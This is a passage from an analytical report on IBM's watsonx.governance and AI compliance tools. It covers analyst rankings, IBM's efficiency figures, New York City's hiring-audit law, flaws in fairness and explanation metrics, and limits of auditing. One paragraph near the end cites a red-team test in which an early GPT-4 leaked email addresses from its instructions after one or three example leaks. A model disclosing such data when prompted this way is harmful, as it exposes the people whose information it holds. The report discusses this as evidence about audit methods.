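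IBM does less well on at least one narrower measure. Gartner's companion report, *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), assesses the same vendors on 13 capabilities, including finding AI systems, managing compliance risk and collecting evidence. Holistic AI reports that it came first for risk and compliance, with 3.90 out of 5. A buyer who mainly wants help with regulation might reasonably care more about the risk and compliance score than about IBM's place in the quadrant.

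IDC, another market research firm, also named IBM a Leader in a 2025 assessment. According to the description that IBM reproduces, IDC's capabilities score covers a supplier's product, marketing and business execution in the short term. Its strategy score covers how well the supplier's plans match what customers will need in three to five years.

These rankings can help a buyer draw up a shortlist and avoid a supplier that may not last. They do not measure whether customers' AI systems discriminate less, make fewer mistakes or break fewer laws after the purchase. Gartner says its publications are opinions and should not be taken as statements of fact, and it does not endorse the vendors it ranks.

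### What results do customers get?

IBM's most detailed results come from its own operations. In the 2025 case study of its Integrated Governance Program, IBM estimates that the time to process a data clearance request fell by 58% for third-party data and by 62% for IBM's own data. The estimates cover eight months from early 2024, when IBM began testing and introducing stricter standards for recording where data comes from.

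IBM does not give the processing times behind these percentages. A 62% cut could mean going from 50 days to 19, or from five hours to under two, which would matter far less to a project. IBM also does not report how many requests it refused before and after the change, so a reader cannot tell whether reviewers became more efficient or less strict. The figures cover permission to use data, not the approval of AI systems or how those systems behave.

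It is also unclear how much of the gain came from watsonx.governance. IBM writes that the data standards "helped contribute" to it, and the programme uses several other IBM products. In March 2024, around the start of the eight months, IBM still described the product's influence on its central governance system as something for future versions.

The same case study gives the number of data sets and models that IBM had approved for potential re-use as more than 2,000 in the headline and more than 1,000 in the text. The headline may use a later count. IBM doesn't report how many of them teams re-used.

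IBM repeats the 62% figure on the watsonx.governance product page but calls it a "reduction in processing time", without mentioning data clearance requests. The page also lists a 150% increase in operational efficiency, more than 2,700 AI use cases under governance and a 50% reduction in internal audit fees, and gives no baseline for any of these figures.

IBM does not say which organisations these three figures come from, or what it means by operational efficiency. If efficiency means work done per hour, a 150% increase means that staff do two and a half times as much in an hour, or the same work in 60% less time. The 2,700 use cases are good evidence that the software can handle a very large inventory, but not that anyone assessed the entries well. Lower audit fees save money for whoever pays them, but they could result from better records or from less thorough audits.

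The customer story on the product page is about Zurich Insurance Group, which replaced an older risk management system with OpenPages. IBM says the change made governance more consistent and workflows smoother, but gives no figures. IBM describes risk management across the company and does not mention a particular AI system.

By December 2026, watsonx.governance had an average rating of 4.3 out of 5 from 89 reviews on G2, a software review site whose reviews AWS Marketplace reproduces. One reviewer praised the factsheets for keeping everything an auditor needs in one place, but found the setup difficult and had to use manual workarounds to connect tools from ServiceNow, SAP and Microsoft. Another moved from an earlier system in three months. Others complained about installing the software on their own machines and about licence costs for small projects. The reviews give buyers a fair idea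 of what the software is like to use, but they do not measure its effect on the people whom AI systems judge.

No independent study appears to have tested whether watsonx.governance makes its customers' AI safer, fairer or more lawful. In the nearest published research, the IBM team used invented use cases to test a prototype that drafts questionnaire answers. A large customer could run a better test by introducing the software in some business units before others and comparing how many serious faults each group caught before release and how many complaints followed.

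Most of the published figures measure speed, cost and volume, and a faster process does not necessarily produce better compliance. In CUBE's *Compliance and risk teams are handling regulatory change faster* (2026), a survey by IBM's new supplier, 61% of firms said they put regulatory changes into practice within a year, up from 26% in 2025. Over the same period, the share confident in their compliance outcomes fell from 59% to 45%. The survey wasn't about IBM's product, and confidence may have fallen because firms became more realistic about their weaknesses.

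## Can a company buy compliance with AI rules?

IBM does not warrant that its products or services will make a client compliant, and it gives no legal advice. At the end of its 2023 privacy office case study, it writes that the client "is responsible for ensuring compliance" with the laws that apply to it. IBM promoted watsonx.governance in stronger terms. Kareem Yusuf called it a "one-stop-shop" at the launch, according to DBTA's *IBM Creates watsonx.governance to Help Businesses and Governments Build Trust*. He predicted that its ability to translate regulations into enforceable policies would become "more essential" as AI regulation took hold.

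The two statements are compatible if read strictly. A "policy" here is one of the customer's own rules, such as a ban on releasing a hiring model without a bias test. The software can enforce that rule by withholding approval, but this does not guarantee that the rule matches the law. Disclaimers like IBM's are also normal in business software, and a vendor can hardly promise more when it doesn't control what customers enter in the questionnaires.

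A company can hand over much of the work but not the legal responsibility. Software can keep the inventory and run the tests, Credo AI can supply the list of obligations, and an outside firm can do the audit. Someone in the company still has to decide whether a law covers a system, whether the evidence is good enough and whether to switch the system off. If they get it wrong, the regulator will normally pursue the company. Good records may still reduce the fine, because regulators often consider a company's precautions when they set it.

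### New York's experiment with paperwork

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, works mainly through documents. It covers automated tools that employers use to hire and promote people. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

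The auditor calculates how often the tool selects applicants of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is calculated as in the loan example, except that the comparison group is always the one selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply with this law, though it may be violating other discrimination laws.

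The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites for the required documents as a job seeker would. In late 2023 the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

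A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the report where nobody can find it. It may also have done the audit and kept it private, which would break the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

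Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. By the researchers' estimate, the fine would be at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. They also said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but one would expect this pattern if they were.

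New York City did little to check whether companies complied with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city department in charge had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

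The department accepted most of the recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, under a new commissioner and with more money and staff. The Comptroller's figures are bad regardless of the warnings from the two law firms, which sell advice to worried employers.

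IBM cites Local Law 144 as an example of the rules in its privacy office's combined workflow, which also helps the company track its own HR systems. Such a workflow could help with the law's weakest point if it makes someone record whether the law applies to each hiring tool and why. But IBM does not say in the case study how many of its hiring tools the law covered or what any audit of them found.

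### Do complete records mean good conduct?

Gilbert, Brożek and Brożek (2023), in *Beyond Bias and Compliance*, argue that people take a team's use of compliance software as a sign of compliance, and then take compliance as a sign that the AI behaves well. They also object that a checklist stays fixed while engineers keep retraining systems such as social media feeds and users keep reacting to them.

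Their white paper promotes their own start-up and criticises the industry in general. It names Credo AI, now IBM's supplier, but mentions IBM only in a footnote. They concede that such frameworks suit narrow uses like credit scoring, so the loan model is a fairly easy case. The objection about static checklists applies only partly to IBM's software, because it can keep testing a model after release.

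New York's audits are better evidence for the worry. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, from 44 published reports. Their study is about hiring tools in general, not IBM. Some auditors had filled gaps in the data with invented applicants, and in at least one case a random-number function had generated the applicants' scores, so those scores had nothing to do with how the tool would score real people. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Critics call the use of a weak audit to make a system look fair "audit-washing".

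Missing data can also make a result look better than it is. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these omissions could shift a group's selection rate. If a tool selects *s* of *n* known applicants in a group, and *x* more applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

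In the earlier example, the tool selected 40 of 100 women. If there were also 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded, and all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool had selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. Where auditors had disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on the worst assumption. The share drops to 28% if the missing applicants resembled the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues admit that the worst case is unlikely, but even the lower figure is too high for anyone to call these tools fair with confidence.

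The best reply is that nobody can hold a company to account without records. New York's experience also supports this, since the Comptroller found the 17 potential problems by reading published audits, and nobody could do the same for employers that had published nothing. Records kept in software like IBM's would also fill some of the gaps. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86% of the audits, and without version numbers they could not tell whether a tool had changed between one year's audit and the next. An up-to-date inventory should contain both the date and the version number.

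The reply is a reason to keep records, but not to treat a complete record as a pass. A reviewer should be able to see how many people each ratio is based on, how many the auditor left out and where the data came from, none of which a green box on a dashboard shows.

### Do the tests measure the right thing?

An honest and complete file can still contain a poor measure. *Risky Analysis* (2023), by Kaye and Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a research group that campaigns on privacy, examined 18 AI governance tools in depth. It found that seven (39%) mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three methods that researchers consider unsuitable for the purpose: fairness tests built on the US four-fifths rule, and the explanation methods SHAP and LIME.

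The sample consisted of written guidance and software from governments and international bodies. It included no commercial platforms, and the research ended just before watsonx.governance went on sale. The sample's connection to IBM is AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit that IBM developed and gave to the Linux Foundation in 2020. One of the toolkit's methods for removing bias draws on research that uses the 80% threshold. Four of the seven tools, including a framework from the US Government Accountability Office, were listed at least partly because they referred to AI Fairness 360.

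A tool could count toward the 39% just by mentioning one of these methods. Chile's purchasing guidance, for example, says only that LIME could be used, and Singapore's financial regulator warned in an earlier document that explanation methods may themselves introduce bias. The 39% therefore measures how widely the methods had spread, not how many tools gave wrong answers. The arguments against the methods matter more to IBM's customers than this figure does, because watsonx.governance offers SHAP, LIME and a fairness ratio that a customer can set to alert at 0.80.

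The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines US agencies issued in 1978 for judging how employers select staff. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, though smaller gaps can also count and larger ones sometimes do not. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb", and in 2023 its chair warned employers not to rely on it alone. In US employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 is therefore a reason to look closer rather than proof of discrimination, and a higher ratio does not guarantee legal protection.

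Programmers have turned the four-fifths rule into a pass mark in other settings. Kaye told VentureBeat, for *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, that it had turned up in tools in Singapore, India and other countries, in contexts unrelated to employment. In lending, the rule can miss a large disparity. If a bank approves 98% of older applicants and 90% of younger ones, the ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, yet the bank refuses younger applicants five times as often.

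Results can also look equal for every group even when there is a large gap between combinations of groups, a problem researchers call "fairness gerrymandering". Suppose a bank gets 100 loan applications from each of four groups.

| Applicants | Men approved | Women approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Older | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 90 of 200 (45%) |
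| Total | 90 of 200 (45%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |

Younger and older applicants get loans at the same rate, and so do women and men, so the ratio is 1 for both comparisons. Yet younger women get loans half as often as younger men. The bank would notice this only if someone checked age and sex together.

SHAP treats a model's inputs as players on a team and scores them with a game theory formula for dividing the team's winnings. In a model of house prices, it might give an area's median income a score of +0.92 and the age of its houses a score of −0.22. But the analyst chooses which inputs count as players, and that choice can change the scores. In one survey that Kaye and Dixon cite, many data scientists who used SHAP could not accurately describe what the scores meant.

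LIME makes small random changes to a case and fits a simple model to the results. A second run on the same case can therefore produce a different explanation. A loan officer could tell an applicant that her debts caused the refusal, then find that the next run points to her job history.

IBM could reply that customers set their own thresholds, choose among several measures and have people review the results. That is a good answer for a bank whose statisticians know that 0.80 is only a convention, but a weaker one for a company that bought the software because it had no such staff. Customers can also use this freedom to choose a laxer threshold. For high-stakes decisions, some researchers recommend a model simple enough to understand directly. A bank could use a points-based scorecard, for example, and would then have less need of SHAP or LIME.

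### Who checks the answers?

A company that uses AI governance software largely assesses its own compliance, and outsiders can't easily check how the software works. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared ten platforms, including watsonx.governance, and found that vendors typically keep the details of how their products work confidential. Several platforms also turn each law into a fixed questionnaire. The paper names Credo AI as one of them but does not name IBM.

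Their comparison lists no supported policies for watsonx.governance. This seems to be a mistake or to describe only the basic package, since IBM sells Compliance Accelerators for the EU AI Act and other rules. The package they priced has the same limits on use cases, users and evaluations as the standard service on Amazon's cloud.

Yang and colleagues have built an alternative that uses a language model to compare a system's documentation with five laws, in under two minutes and for about $3. Its violation scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.63. This check could be a cheap second opinion, though it also depends on what the development team chose to write down.

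IBM also has a commercial interest in the rules. In its review of the ethics board's first five years, IBM writes that it has advocated "precision regulation", or rules for particular uses of AI, since the board began in 2019. It has also supported the risk-based approach of the EU AI Act. Under such rules, companies have to sort their uses of AI by risk, and IBM sells software to do this. The review's web page advertises watsonx.governance and consulting on the Act.

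IBM favoured stricter rules for riskier uses of AI about four years before watsonx.governance existed, so it did not invent this position to sell the product. Many people with nothing to sell also hold it. Still, IBM profits when the rules are complicated enough to need software, and lawmakers should remember this when IBM advises them on how much documentation to require.

In IBM's defence, customers can share their files with regulators and outside auditors, and IBM publishes the AI Risk Atlas for anyone to use. An auditor who gets the underlying test data can repeat the calculations without trusting IBM or its customer. But the customer usually decides what an auditor sees, and often pays the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that gave tools "passed" ratings even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which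 that firm failed a tool.

A public list of risks like the Atlas is only the start of an audit. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* illustrates this with leaks of personal information. In a public test, an early version of GPT-4 revealed none of the email addresses in its instructions when a user simply asked for them. It revealed them in 51% of trials after one example of a leak and in 84% after three. A file that only listed the risk would look the same in all three cases, and an average of 45% would hide how easily the protection failed.

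IBM's open-source toolkit links some of the risks to tests. Eticas, an auditor and one of the critics, also withholds information. It publishes its thresholds for a worked example but keeps most of the others private.

### Models the customer cannot open

Many companies lease their AI from vendors. Most employers that use automated hiring tools do, according to *Null Compliance*, but New York City's Local Law 144 places its duties on the employers because the city has no authority over developers based elsewhere. Neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings, and governance software doesn't give them that access. The software can store the documents the vendor supplies and test the model's answers, but it can't show what the vendor left out.

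Testing the answers is still very useful, because applicants are harmed by the decision and not by the training data. An employer that tests the tool on its own applicants can even learn more than it would from the vendor's audit. New York allows auditors to pool data from several employers, although each may set a different pass mark. Suppose 80% of men and 76% of women score above 50 on a screening test, but only 20% of men and 12% of women score above 80. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.95 for an employer with a pass mark of 50, but 0.6 for one with a pass mark of 80. A pooled audit could hide the second employer's problem. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that a vendor's audit complies with the law.

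A bank can't answer some questions by examining a rented model's outputs, such as whether the developer had the right to use the training data, or whether the model did well on a published test because that data included the questions. For these, it needs documents from the supplier, as FactSheets originally proposed. A large bank can refuse to sign a contract that doesn't require them. A small firm will usually have to accept the standard terms, and should then record in its inventory what the supplier would not disclose.
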